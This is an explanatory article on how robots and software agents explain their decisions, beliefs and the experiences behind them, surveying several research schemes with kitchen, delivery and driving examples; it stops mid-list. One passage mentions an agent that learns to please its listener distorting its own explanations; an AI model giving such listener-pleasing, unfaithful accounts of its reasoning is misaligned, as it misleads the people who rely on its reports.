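# Layered explanations of autonomous decisions: what an agent decided, what it believed and what experience it relied on

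## What it means to explain a decision, a belief and an experience

Robots and software agents choose many of their actions without a person directing them, and the people who work with them often want to know why they chose one action over another. A layered explanation separates three kinds of answer: what the agent decided, what it believed when it decided, and which observations or training those beliefs came from. Sridharan and Meadows proposed this separation for robots in *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), drawing on older work on programs that explain their own reasoning.

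*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes a household case in which the answers differ. A person asks a kitchen robot to move the used cups from the table to the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, so the person expects it to go there first. Instead, it goes to the dishwasher and opens the door.

The robot could explain this by its decision to open the dishwasher first and fetch the cups afterwards. It could also cite its belief that the door was closed, or the experience behind that belief. For example, its camera had shown the door closed a minute earlier, or past attempts had taught it that a cup will not go in while the door is shut. All of these explanations can be true at once. The explanation from experience is an addition to the original case, since Wang and colleagues model the robot's beliefs as statements with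 no record of where each one came from.

In this literature, an agent is a robot or program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out. Its goal is the state it works towards, here a used cup in the dishwasher. A belief is a statement about the world that the agent stores and treats as true or probably true. The kitchen robot believes that the door is closed, that one used cup and one clean cup are on the table, and that its gripper is empty. An observation is what a sensor or a person reports at a particular moment. A belief can outlast the observation. If somebody opens the door behind the robot, its belief that the door is closed becomes false without the robot detecting the change.

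A plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. The robot's plan for storing a cup applies to used cups, and its steps are to open the dishwasher if necessary, go to the table, pick up the cup, return and put it down. Opening the dishwasher has its own smaller plan, which applies only when the door is not open and the gripper is empty. The robot opens the dishwasher before fetching the cup because it could not use this smaller plan while holding one. Programmers call an agent built this way a BDI agent because it has explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to).

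The person in the kitchen probably wants to know why the robot went to the dishwasher rather than the table. A contrastive explanation answers that question. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, point out that people who ask why an agent did something often mean to ask why it did not do something else, and usually leave the alternative unspoken. A counterfactual describes what the agent would have done if some fact had been different. For example, if the door had been open, the robot would have gone to the table first.

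### How people explain what people do

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on how people explain each other's behaviour. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this research is a good starting point for designing agents that explain themselves. Following de Graaf and Malle, he argues that because people ascribe human-like traits to machines, they will expect a machine's explanations to use the concepts they apply to human behaviour.

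Robotics researchers borrow most directly from the psychologist Bertram Malle's account. According to *Folk Theory of Mind* (Malle, 2005), people first sort behaviour into intentional and unintentional. They explain unintentional behaviour by citing causes, and intentional action mostly by citing reasons. Reasons are the desires and beliefs, or less often a liking for the action itself, in light of which the person formed the intention to act. They have two defining features. They are subjective, so "she thought she was late for her class" explains why a woman rushed off even if she was early. They are also rational, in the weak sense that the action has to be a sensible thing to do given those desires and beliefs.

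A person's reasons have what Malle calls a causal history, the factors that led the person to have those reasons. Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, illustrate the difference with a mother, Jessie, who punishes her son. "She thought that he was the one who broke the window" gives her reason, while "She is a tyrant" gives part of that reason's causal history. Jessie may well have reasoned from the broken window to the punishment, but she did not reason from her own tyranny. Causal histories also include childhood experience, culture, past behaviour, bodily states and cues in the situation that trigger a belief or desire.

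People explain their own actions differently from the actions of others. In six studies with over 600 participants and more than 5,000 explanations, Knobe and Malle report that people explaining their own actions gave about one and a half times as many reasons as observers did, while observers gave about twice as many causal histories. People explaining themselves also cited far more beliefs than desires, while observers cited slightly more desires than beliefs. The likely cause is unequal knowledge. An observer can often guess what someone wants from general social rules, but rarely knows which circumstances the person noticed or which alternatives they weighed. The kitchen example follows this pattern, because the person who gave the order knows the goal but not what the agent believed about the door.

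When this account is applied to machines, listeners may attribute beliefs to a machine that it does not have. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a human tries to trick a Pepper robot by moving a ball from under one cup to under another while the robot looks away. Nineteen per cent attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief about being deceived, which is a belief about another mind and arguably one such robots cannot form. An explanation phrased in terms of belief therefore needs to correspond to something in the agent's memory, as it does by construction in BDI agents.

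### Where the three layers fit this account

Malle's category of reasons covers the decision and belief layers. The decision layer contains the goal (a desire, in Malle's terms), the intention it led to, and the alternative the agent passed over. The belief layer contains belief reasons. The experience layer corresponds more loosely to part of the causal history.

Causal history is a much broader notion than experience. It includes the fact that a programmer wrote the plan so that the door comes first, which is part of the history of the robot's reasons but not something the robot experienced. It also includes the person's order, which explains why the robot has its goal. The experience layer has no obvious place for the origin of a goal, because it concerns where beliefs came from.

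A robot's observations also differ from what Malle calls a causal history. In his account, a causal history works mechanically, so the agent need not be aware of it and it gives the action no rational support. A robot's observations usually do support its beliefs, because they are its evidence. In an example from Sridharan and Meadows, a simulated baking robot explains how it learned that a baking tray can hold ingredients by reporting that it poured cocoa onto one and observed the cocoa there. This reply both describes how the belief arose and justifies it. Training that adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network is closer to a causal history in Malle's sense, since the agent may have no access to the examples that shaped it and so cannot offer them as grounds.

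The layers do not cover everything people explain. If a cup slips from a robot's gripper, the robot did not decide to drop it, so the right explanation gives only the cause. Thellman and de Graaf therefore require that a robot be able to tell its own intentional actions from accidents before it explains either. People also explain how an action was possible by citing skill, effort or opportunity (a player hit her free throws because she had practised all week). An account of decisions, beliefs and experiences does not include these factors by default.

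### Layer, detail and truth

An explanation can become longer and more detailed without reaching a deeper layer. "The door was closed" and "the door was closed, my gripper was empty, one cup was used and the other clean" both belong to the belief layer. Similarly, a robot could describe its decision as one trip to the dishwasher or as a dozen short movements across the floor without mentioning its beliefs. Sridharan and Meadows treat the level of detail as a separate set of choices from what the explanation describes.

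Whether an agent's belief is true of the world is a separate question from whether the explanation is true of the agent. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what actually caused the action. Suppose somebody had opened the dishwasher without the robot noticing. "I believed the door was closed" would still be faithful, because that mistaken belief caused the robot to go there. Knobe and Malle compare "she is taking an umbrella because it's going to rain" with "because she thinks it's going to rain". Both sentences explain the action by the same belief, but only in the first does the explainer endorse it. People explaining their own actions used about twice as many statements of the first kind as observers did, and people instructed to appear rational use them more. When a robot's belief is mistaken, leaving out "I believed" makes the error harder to find.

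Suppose instead that a programmer had fixed the route so that the robot always visits the dishwasher first, whether the door is open or shut. The answer about the door would sound just as good, and it would still belong to the belief layer and could be as detailed as anyone wanted, but it would be false as an explanation of the action. Some explanation methods allow this kind of error. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, a review by Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), describes post-hoc explanations, which a system produces after the decision, as not necessarily following the reasoning that led to it.

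### Why a well-liked explanation may not help

User studies measure at least two things. One is perceived usefulness, which is a person's own rating of an explanation. Another is measured understanding, which is how well the person does on a test, such as predicting the agent's next action or finding its fault.

In the kitchen study, Wang and colleagues measured satisfaction by having 33 people from academic institutions rate explanations of a robot's surprising actions on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the key circumstances behind the action averaged 4.38, those that listed the robot's current beliefs at length averaged 3.88, and those that gave only the high-level goal averaged 1.59. The participants didn't have to predict the robot's behavior. A prediction test might have asked what the robot would do if the door were shut and it already had a cup in its gripper. Someone who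 had heard only that the door was closed could have been entirely satisfied with that explanation, but would probably predict wrongly that the robot opens the door, because its plan for doing so requires an empty gripper. Ratings reflect how well an explanation settles the listener's immediate question, so a prediction test is needed to check whether the explanation also carries over to a new case.

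Ratings also depend on what the listener already knows. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) found that participants rated purpose-based explanations of driving significantly higher than counterfactual ones, whether the driver was a person or a machine. In the kitchen, by contrast, explanations that gave the goal scored poorly. The studies compared different things, but one plausible reason for the difference is that the person in the kitchen had set the goal and learned nothing from hearing it again, whereas someone watching a car change lanes does not know why it is doing so. Neither result shows that the explanations helped people understand the agent better.

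Before there were explainable robots, Southwick (1991) warned in *Explaining reasoning* that an explanation can make a user happy with a system's conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. He proposed judging an explanation by whether it enables the user to act on or refute the conclusion. Sado and colleagues cite a later study by Hase and Bansal, which found that the explanations people considered good were not the same as the ones that helped them predict a system's behaviour.

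### Early self-explaining systems

Southwick was reviewing expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge, typically as if-then rules. The model for their explanations was MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that kept a trace of the rules it used. A user could ask why it wanted a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it replied by walking up or down the trace. Southwick distinguished this kind of answer from two others, using a program that blames a clogged fuel filter for a dead engine:

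- A reasoning-trace explanation repeats the steps: the user reported a spluttering engine, and a rule links spluttering to the filter.
- A strategic explanation describes the approach to the problem: there are three engine subsystems to check, and the symptoms pointed to the fuel system first.
- A deep explanation gives the underlying mechanism: a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor.

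Users often need to know the mechanism behind a rule to understand it. MYCIN, for example, had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under seven, which is puzzling without the fact that the drug discolours young children's teeth. A deep explanation in this sense justifies a rule with facts about medicine or engines, but it does not cover how the program acquired the rule, so Southwick's scheme has no real counterpart to the experience layer. In most of these systems there was little experience to report, because an engineer had typed in the rules.

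*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) moved from explaining conclusions to explaining actions. It describes Debrief, a program that answered questions about missions flown by a simulated fighter pilot. During a mission, Debrief recorded the pilot's decisions and working-memory changes. When a user later asked about a decision, Debrief reconstructed the situation, disconnected the decision procedure from the simulator and reran it to check that it made the same choice. Debrief then removed features of the situation one at a time and reran the procedure. If the choice changed, the feature had mattered. Explaining the decision to start using weapons against an unknown aircraft took seven reruns, two to establish that the aircraft was relevant and five to find which of its properties were. Debrief stored the results, so similar decisions in later missions needed fewer reruns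 or none.

This method is counterfactual, and although it produces explanations after the fact, they depend on the agent's own decision procedure. Debrief gave the factors behind the weapons decision, along with an action the pilot might have taken under slightly different circumstances, which was to fly closer to the aircraft. It explained each belief by returning to the situation in which the belief had arisen. For instance, the pilot believed that its rules of engagement allowed an attack because the aircraft was known to be hostile, electronic means had identified it, and a radar plane had confirmed the identification. Johnson notes that for each new agent, someone has to specify which parts of working memory are relevant to explanation and which decisions the program should be able to explain.

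In 2017 Pat Langley, Ben Meadows, Mohan Sridharan and Dongkyu Choi named the general ability "explainable agency" in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. According to Sridharan and Meadows, the paper outlined the capabilities an agent needs to explain its decisions. Sado and colleagues illustrate this ability with a robot that returns from an exploration task and answers its supervisor's questions. The robot should be able to explain the choices it made while planning and the alternatives it considered, report which actions it carried out and why, and describe how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, all in terms the supervisor can follow. This list does not include explaining where the robot's beliefs came from, which Sridharan and Meadows made a separate item in 2019.

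## The 2019 proposal by Sridharan and Meadows, and other schemes of levels

The experiences behind a robot's beliefs came into the proposal late. An earlier symposium version, *A Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sridharan and Meadows, 2019), lists what a robot should be able to describe: its knowledge, beliefs, actions, goals and decisions, the rationale for the decisions, and its underlying strategies or models. The introduction mentions experiences that informed the beliefs, but the list does not include them. In the journal article that followed, Sridharan and Meadows added them to the list, which is the second of their five guiding principles. For each principle they describe what could go wrong without it:

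1. An explanation should give information specific to the task and the question, at a suitable level of abstraction. Otherwise a robot might report only that it moved somewhere and then used something to act on something.
2. A robot should be able to describe its decisions and their rationale, its knowledge and beliefs, the experiences that informed those beliefs, and its underlying strategies or models. It should be able to do this while it works. Otherwise it may have no suitable answer to some questions about its decisions, its beliefs or past events.
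3. The software that generates explanations should have as few parts as possible that suit only one task or domain. Sridharan and Meadows contrast their approach with a system by Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, in which a robot narrates its route through a building. Narrating anything else would require changes to that system's architecture.
4. The software should take account of what the person understands and of their feedback. A robot that ignored feedback could respond to "please be more concise" by repeating itself.
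5. The knowledge behind the explanations should allow non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new observation can make the robot withdraw an earlier conclusion. Otherwise the robot can explain its actions only with the knowledge it started out with.

These failures are hypothetical. Sridharan and Meadows describe them alongside dialogues with a simulated robot, but they did not test them by removing a principle from the software. They based the principles on their reading of earlier research.

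The fourth principle became weaker between the two versions. In the symposium paper the software should "model and use" human understanding, while in the article it should "consider" it. The weaker wording fits the software better, because the simulated robot picks up cues from the wording of a request and otherwise keeps its previous settings or a default. Two people with very different knowledge who typed the same first question would therefore get the same answer.

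### What to describe, and how finely

Sridharan and Meadows characterise the detail of an explanation with three axes:

- Representation abstraction is the resolution at which the robot describes the world. At a coarse resolution, the world contains rooms, cups and books. At a fine resolution, it contains grid cells within the rooms and parts of objects, such as a cup's handle and base.
- Communication specificity is what the robot focuses on. To explain why it took the longer of two corridors, it could mention only how crowded they were. It could also add its energy level, its ability to move safely and its aim of completing tasks safely.
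- Communication verbosity is how comprehensive the reply is. To explain a plan, the robot could give only the last action and how it achieves the goal, or every action in the plan. It could also give every action with its preconditions (what must be true before the robot can act) and its effects.

The method for producing an explanation has six steps. The robot parses the question, chooses a position on each axis, and then decides what to describe, which may be a choice it made, the justification for the choice, a piece of knowledge, a belief, or the experience that informed a belief. It reasons over its knowledge to find the relevant items and fits them to the chosen level of detail. It then turns the result into sentences. Finally, it uses the person's feedback to revise its position on the axes.

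The symposium version had only four steps, with no separate step for parsing the question or reasoning about the answer. Both versions set the level of detail separately from the content, and feedback changes only the detail, so a person who asks for more gets a longer or finer account of the same thing. To move from a decision to the belief behind it, they have to ask a new question, and the software uses key words such as "where", "why" and "describe" to identify the kind of explanation they want. This could be a problem for someone who is puzzled by a robot but doesn't know whether the cause is its plan, its beliefs or its sensors.

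Sridharan and Meadows describe a three-dimensional space whose dimensions are abstraction, specificity and verbosity. The robot can describe its decisions, beliefs and experiences from any point in that space, so it could report an observation as coarsely or as finely as a decision. Wang and colleagues merge these two parts of the proposal when they cite the article as proposing a three-dimensional structure of decisions, underlying beliefs and experiential basis, for multi-level explanations that fit users' needs.

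Sridharan and Meadows define the three terms so that beliefs underlie decisions and experiences inform beliefs. These definitions make it reasonable to read the three as ordered layers, but Sridharan and Meadows do not call them layers or suggest that a robot should go through them in order. Their claims about adjusting an explanation concern the axes instead.

In practice, the axes do not completely separate content from detail. In the corridor example, crowdedness is a belief and completing tasks safely is a goal, so the more specific explanation also adds a goal. At the highest verbosity, the robot lists preconditions, which in the kitchen case would include the closed dishwasher door. A person who asked only for a fuller account of the plan could therefore learn the relevant belief, along with many irrelevant ones.

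Specificity and verbosity are also hard to tell apart. The symposium paper calls the two corridor explanations "brief" and "elaborate", which sounds like a difference in verbosity. When someone asks the simulated robot for more detail, it can draw on more related facts and describe them more fully at the same time.

### The book delivery at two resolutions

The main example is a simulated robot in a building with a study, an office, a workshop and a kitchen. After the robot delivers two books, a person asks it to describe the plan it executed. The robot reports that it moved to the study, put a small programming book on a table and picked up a large robotics book from the same table. Then it moved to the office and gave the robotics book to an engineer.

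When the person asks for more detail, the robot switches from its coarse description of the building to its fine one. It now reports that it moved to cell c2 in the study and then to cell c4, where it put down the hardcover programming book. It picked up the softcover robotics book by the spine, returned to cell c2, went on to cell c7 in the office and handed over the book.

The article is inconsistent about this switch. In their list of the software's steps, Sridharan and Meadows write that a request for more detail directs the robot to select a "coarser" resolution. This is presumably a slip, because in the dialogue the robot selects the finer resolution, and their comment on the dialogue confirms that the software uses the fine-resolution description.

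Both replies describe what the robot did. The second includes more places and more parts of books, but it doesn't explain why the robot made any of the movements or how it knew where the robotics book was. To get a reason, the person has to ask why the robot moved to cell c4. The robot replies that it had to retrieve the robotics book from the table, and that the table is in that cell. This answer gives a purpose and a belief about where the table is. When the person asks why the robot believes that an encyclopedia is in the study, the robot's answer includes an observation.

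The two versions of the paper give different reasons for the robot's move to cell c4. In the symposium version, the robot went there because it had to put down the programming book. In the plan described, the robot carried out both purposes at that table, so each answer is true but incomplete. Neither version describes a rule for choosing between purposes when one action serves two.

The baking robot gives less detail when a person asks for it. Its first account of making biscuits identifies the equipment by colour, size and material, for example as a small yellow ingredient bowl and a medium-sized silver metallic baking tray. When the person asks for a concise and relevant description, the robot keeps nearly all the steps but replaces these phrases with internal labels such as "bowl5". When the person asks it to be even more concise, it combines the pouring and mixing into one sentence and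 describes the whole task in six sentences.

The last reply reads like a summary a person might give. The middle one is shorter than the first but probably less useful, since someone standing in the kitchen can find a yellow bowl more easily than bowl5. Sridharan and Meadows acknowledge that descriptions low in both specificity and verbosity are confusing, while those high in both are unambiguous. They did not test the explanations on readers, so they could not show where between these extremes an explanation is short enough to follow and still clear.

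### How the robot plans, and what the trials measured

The robot can describe the same delivery at two resolutions because it reasons and keeps records at both. Given a goal, it first uses logic and the coarse description to plan a series of abstract actions, such as moving to the study. The coarse description includes general rules with exceptions, for example that books are usually in the library but cookbooks are in the kitchen.

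For each abstract action, the robot then selects only the relevant part of the fine description. To move from the office to the kitchen, for example, it considers the cells in those two rooms and ignores the rules for picking things up. It plans a sequence of concrete actions and carries them out using probabilistic models of its sensing and movement. It adds the outcomes to a fine-resolution history and what it concludes from them to a coarse-resolution history. Sridharan and Meadows compare this arrangement to a logician and a statistician working together.

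When a concrete action has a highly probable outcome, the robot records that outcome in its fine-resolution history as certain. An explanation drawn from the history could therefore present as fact something the robot had only found very likely. However, the robot sometimes keeps the probability. When asked how likely it is that a bowl contains cocoa, the baking robot replies that it is 95% sure there is none.

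To test whether the method could cope with larger problems, Sridharan and Meadows ran 10,000 simulated trials with the delivery robot. They used two versions of the building, one with four cells in each room and another with 100. They varied the starting situation, the goal and the questions, and generated explanations at three settings. The low setting was the most abstract, least specific and least verbose, the high setting was the opposite, and the medium setting lay between them. The average times to produce an explanation were:

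| Building | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cells per room | 0.00014 | 0.00025 | 0.0027 |
| 100 cells per room | 0.00041 | 0.0154 | 0.232 |

The article's table gives no unit for the times. If they are in seconds, as seems likely, even the slowest average is under a quarter of a second. The figures exclude the time the robot spends planning and acting, which Sridharan and Meadows say is longer.

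The ratios between the times are the same whatever the unit. With 25 times as many cells in each room, the time rises about threefold at the low setting, 62-fold at the medium setting and 86-fold at the high setting. Fine detail therefore takes much longer to compute when the building is divided into smaller cells, and it also becomes hard to read. According to the symposium version, the fine-resolution account of the book delivery takes about 1,000 steps when each room has 100 cells. Sridharan and Meadows say that people would not often ask for so much detail about a building divided so finely. This is plausible, but the simulation involved no people, so it cannot confirm the claim.

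The trials don't show which axis caused the extra time, because all three changed together. The medium setting also has "medium abstraction", but the software had only two resolutions, and the article doesn't explain what lies between them.

The trials also measured accuracy, but only loosely. For each trial, Sridharan and Meadows computed a reference explanation by reasoning with complete knowledge of the simulated world. They counted the robot's own explanation as reasonable if it included most of the objects and attributes in the reference, and they report that every trial met this standard. They do not say what share counts as "most". The criterion also doesn't cover how the objects are connected, so an explanation could pass by naming the right book, table and room even if it gave the wrong reason for going there.

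The reference also creates a problem for explanations of belief. Suppose the robot goes to the library because it wrongly believes a book is there. A faithful explanation would report that mistaken belief, but the reference, computed with complete knowledge, would put the book where it really is. A more faithful answer could therefore be further from the reference. The trials show that the software can quickly produce explanations that mention mostly the right things. They do not test whether those explanations give the real cause of an action or help anyone understand it.

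No people took part in the evaluation. Sridharan and Meadows left studies with human participants, and tests of the explanations on physical robots, to future work.

### Other ways of dividing explanations

Sridharan and Meadows found little earlier research on robots that recount their decisions, the beliefs behind them and the experiences behind those beliefs. Besides Southwick's categories, they cite a scheme by Sheh with three depths of explanation: which attributes a model uses, how it uses them, and how the model came about. The last comes close to the experience layer, since for a learning system it would include training, but it concerns the origin of a whole model. A person who asks why a robot thinks a book is in the study probably wants to hear about a particular observation.

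Several other schemes divide explanations into levels. *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) bases its levels on research into animal behaviour. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich) applies levels from research on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening in a system and what will happen next. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) divides explanations by the reader's role.

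| Scheme | Levels | What changes between levels | Where experience appears | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sridharan and Meadows | Decisions, beliefs, experiences | What the explanation describes | As a separate kind of content | Other people's beliefs and expectations |
| Dazeley and colleagues | Reactive, disposition, social, cultural, plus reflective | Whose mental states the explanation includes | Current input is reactive; memory is part of disposition | A separate place for the evidence behind a belief |
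| Cao and colleagues | Perception, comprehension, projection | What the explanation helps a person grasp | Earlier trials train the robot's self-assessment, but it does not report them | The agent's reasons for choosing one action over another |
| Yan and colleagues | Implementation, design, domain | The vocabulary and the intended reader | Perceptions are events in the record, with no level of their own | A distinction between goals, beliefs and their sources |

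#### Levels based on whose mind the explanation describes

The lowest level in the scheme of Dazeley and colleagues is a reactive explanation, which covers only the agent's response to what it perceives at that moment. A disposition explanation adds the agent's internal state, such as its beliefs and goals. A social explanation includes the agent's model of what others believe or intend, and a cultural explanation includes what the agent thinks others expect of it. Dazeley and colleagues illustrate the two lower levels with a vervet monkey moving towards a rich colour in the trees. The reactive explanation is that it saw what could be fruit, but this doesn't justify the movement without the disposition explanation that it wanted sweet fruit.

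Their main example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian crossing the road. They list answers that such a car might give, which fit the four levels:

- It did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle (reactive).
- It was keeping to the right lane because its exit was approaching (disposition).
- It believed that the person was giving way (social).
- It believed that it had the right of way and that the person would expect it to continue (cultural).

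The last two answers add to the 2019 proposal. Sridharan and Meadows would presumably treat a belief about a pedestrian's intentions like any other belief, without marking it as a belief about another mind. The distinction matters when someone is looking for a fault, because a car that fails to detect a person needs a different repair from one that detects the person but misjudges what they will do.

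Dazeley and colleagues do not claim that any of these answers was the real one. They cite preliminary findings that the car's system detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary. Emergency braking was not enabled, to avoid erratic driving. On that account, people's choice about how the car should operate is an important part of the explanation. That choice has no obvious place in the four levels or among decisions, beliefs and experiences. Dazeley and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may also be a mechanical failure, a wrong setting or a manufacturing fault.

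Experience has no level of its own in this scheme. The agent's current perceptions belong to the reactive level, while its memories belong to the disposition level, along with its beliefs, goals and any emotions. "I believed the book was in the study", "I wanted the book" and "I saw the book there this morning" would therefore all count as disposition explanations. The scheme allows for both learned and built-in beliefs, but it doesn't separate an explanation that gives a belief from one that gives its source.

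A reflective explanation does not fill this gap. It runs alongside the four levels and describes how the agent generated or selected the explanation it gave. For example, if the car said it thought the pedestrian was giving way, a reflective explanation would describe how it reached that conclusion. Dazeley and colleagues want this kind of explanation to be independent of the agent's learning, memory and rewards, so that an agent that has learned to please its listener cannot distort it. That independence may make the explanation more trustworthy, but it also means that the explanation does not report past experience.

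The scheme that Dazeley and colleagues propose gives conversation a larger role than the 2019 method does. The agent works out from the person's questions and reactions which level of explanation they need, then looks for causes at that level. The person can reject an answer or ask for a deeper one, so feedback can change the content of an explanation as well as its detail. The model is conceptual, and Dazeley and colleagues say that building such a system is well beyond the scope of their paper.

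#### Levels based on situation awareness

Cao and colleagues take their levels from a framework by Sanneman and colleagues. Perception-level explanations describe the inputs and outputs of an agent's model. Comprehension-level explanations describe the model itself. Projection-level explanations describe what the agent will do in future or how changing the input would change the output.

They apply the framework to a simulated robot that arranges nine blocks on a table. Its decision-making software depends on assumptions about the blocks, the task and the robot's hardware, and separate functions check whether each assumption holds. A statistical model uses the results to estimate the robot's chance of success. In one trial, the robot estimated this chance at about 0.05 and reported that it would have been 0.75 if one violated assumption, labelled "setup grippable", had held.

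The list of violated assumptions belongs to the perception level. Cao and colleagues place the chance of success at two levels, because it helps a person interpret the current situation and predict the outcome. The counterfactual belongs to the same two levels. These levels therefore classify information by what a person can do with it, whereas the 2019 proposal classifies information by what it is about. In terms of layers, a robot's estimate of its own chance of success is a belief about the future.

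The framework is useful because it addresses whether a person can anticipate what comes next, which neither a list of past actions nor a well-supported belief guarantees. But the block robot's explanations don't cover why it chose to flip a block over rather than separate two that were touching. Cao and colleagues treat explanations of why one policy was chosen over another as a different type, which theirs are meant to supplement.

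These explanations also leave out the experience behind the estimate. The statistical model learned from 47 earlier trials, 31 of them successful, but the robot doesn't mention them when it reports its chance of success. Cao and colleagues suggest that if the model made its estimate by finding the most similar past trials, the robot could include those trials in its explanation. It could then say, for example, "I failed in most of the trials that looked like this one". They would assign this explanation from experience to the comprehension level, with other information about how the model works.

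There is little evidence that the explanations help. Cao and colleagues themselves judged samples from the 19 test trials, and they point out that they already knew what labels like "setup grippable" meant because they had designed the assumptions. They left a user study to future work.

#### Levels based on the reader's role

Yan and colleagues base their three levels of explanation on who might question a BDI agent. The implementation level is for developers, who need to know what the program did. The design level is for designers, who need to know how the agent's goals and intentions led to its action. The domain level is for end users, who want to know how the action relates to the system's purpose.

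The software records events as the agent runs and turns them into a narrative, a list of sentences about what happened. Yan and colleagues define each level as

$$L_i = \langle E_i, b_i, \rho_i \rangle$$

where $E_i$ is the set of events that can occur at level $i$. The function $b_i$ links each event to the events one level down that it summarises, and $\rho_i$ links each event to others at the same level that explain it. A designer can therefore follow an explanation in terms of goals and intentions without reading any code.

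Explanations at neighbouring levels must also agree. If one event explains another at the design level, the program events beneath the first must explain the program events beneath the second. This rule prevents the levels from contradicting each other, but it doesn't guarantee that either explanation gives the true cause. That depends on how a developer defines $\rho_i$, and Yan and colleagues deliberately leave the definition of causality open. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026), a summary published a year later, describes a "trivial" first version of $\rho_i$ for the implementation level, which explains each event by the closest goal connected to the same intention.

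Their example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner but has to respect a daily limit. When the robot refuses a request, the three levels describe the refusal as follows:

- At the domain level, the robot refused because it had verified that it could not satisfy the request, given the daily limit.
- At the design level, the robot had no applicable plan for its goal that the owner should have a beer, so it used a plan called "too_much_beer" to handle the failure.
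- At the implementation level, a list of 12 events covers the start of the robot's reasoning cycle, the incoming message, the selection of a plan, the sending of the reply and the removal of the goal.

All three describe the same refusal, with much more technical detail at the bottom level than at the top. This is closer to the axis of representation abstraction than to the separation between decisions, beliefs and experiences. The main difference from the 2019 axis is that the vocabulary here changes with the reader's job, whereas the delivery robot changes the size of the places and objects it mentions. A single level can include goals, beliefs and perceptions as events.

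The prototype produces explanations at the implementation and design levels. It does not yet cover the domain level, which is meant for end users and would be most useful to the robot's owner. That level requires additional knowledge about what people expect the system to do, and Yan and colleagues still list it as future work in the 2026 summary.

The framework allows a chain of explanations to lead back to experience. An action can be explained by a goal, and the goal by something the agent perceived. But Yan and colleagues suggest that some events, such as reading a value from a sensor, may need no explanation, so the chain can end there. A person who suspects a faulty sensor would need an explanation of the reading itself.

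The code for the beer robot shows why the missing layer matters. The robot stores the date and time of each delivery, and concludes that the owner has had too much when the day's count is greater than the limit of ten. It therefore delivers an eleventh beer and refuses only the twelfth, telling the owner that the Department of Health does not allow more than ten beers a day. Neither this message nor any of the three narratives mentions the stored deliveries. An explanation from experience would have been "I have already brought you eleven beers today", and an owner who heard it alongside the stated limit could have spotted the error.

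## Explaining the decision

To explain a decision, software needs a record of what the agent did, its goal and the other actions it could have taken. The software uses this record to give a reason for the choice, which may be a goal, a preference between two options, or a fact without which the agent would have chosen differently. An agent chooses based on its beliefs, so that fact is usually something the agent believed. Most explanations of a decision therefore include part of the belief layer.

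How the software finds the reason depends on how much of the agent it can read. A BDI agent stores its goals and plans explicitly, so the software can look them up. Some robots instead run a control program that the software can rerun under changed conditions. If the software can do neither, an observer has to work from recorded behaviour.

### Reading the reason from a plan

Wang and colleagues wrote an algorithm for BDI robots that gives the circumstances behind an action, the kind of content that people in their survey had rated highest. It takes in the action to be explained, $a_i$, the plan it belongs to, $\pi_i$, and that plan's parents, $\mathcal{P}(\pi_i)$, which are the larger plans that led the robot to adopt it. It puts out a set of conditions and a short list of actions:

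$$\Gamma_i=\bigcup_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}(\pi_i)}\gamma(\pi),\qquad E(a_i)=\bigl(\Gamma_i,\,(a_i,\dots,a_k)\bigr)$$

$\gamma(\pi)$ is the set of conditions under which the robot may use plan $\pi$, and $a_k$ is the first action, starting from $a_i$, that changes one of the collected conditions. If no action changes one, the list continues to the end of the plan.

In the dishwasher case, the action to explain is the robot's trip to the dishwasher. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

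1. The trip belongs to the small plan for opening the dishwasher, whose parent is the plan for storing a used cup.
2. The storing plan requires that the cup is used. The opening plan requires that the door is not open and that the gripper is empty. The algorithm collects all three conditions.
3. It then checks the steps of the opening plan in order. Going to the dishwasher changes none of the three conditions, but opening the door changes one of them, so the search stops there.
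4. The output is the three conditions, followed by the two actions of going to the dishwasher and opening its door.

The robot could explain in English that it is going to the dishwasher to open the door, because the cup is used, the door is closed and its gripper is empty.

This example does not match the formal definition. Wang and colleagues define the parents of a plan as the plans above it, but in the example the set of parents also includes the current plan. A program that followed the definition literally would collect only the condition that the cup is used, so the robot would give that as its reason for opening the dishwasher and leave out the closed door. The list of actions would stay the same, because opening the door happens to be the last step of the plan. A plan with no parent would get no conditions at all. The example is presumably what Wang and colleagues intended, and adding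 the current plan to the definition would fix the problem.

Even with this correction, the algorithm doesn't account for the alternative the person had in mind, which was to go to the table first. The robot is storing the cup because it is used, but that would be equally true if the robot had started at the table. The algorithm also leaves out why the order of the steps matters, so the person has to work out that the robot could not have opened the door while holding a cup.

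### Explaining one option against another

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) includes the alternative in the question, as in "Why did you do X instead of Y?" The method uses a goal-plan tree, a diagram in which each goal branches into smaller goals and actions. For some goals the agent must follow every branch, and for others it must choose one.

His example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get poor free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, decent free coffee from Ann's office if she is there, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. Ann is out. The agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the full explanation contains six factors:

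- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had a card of its own.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
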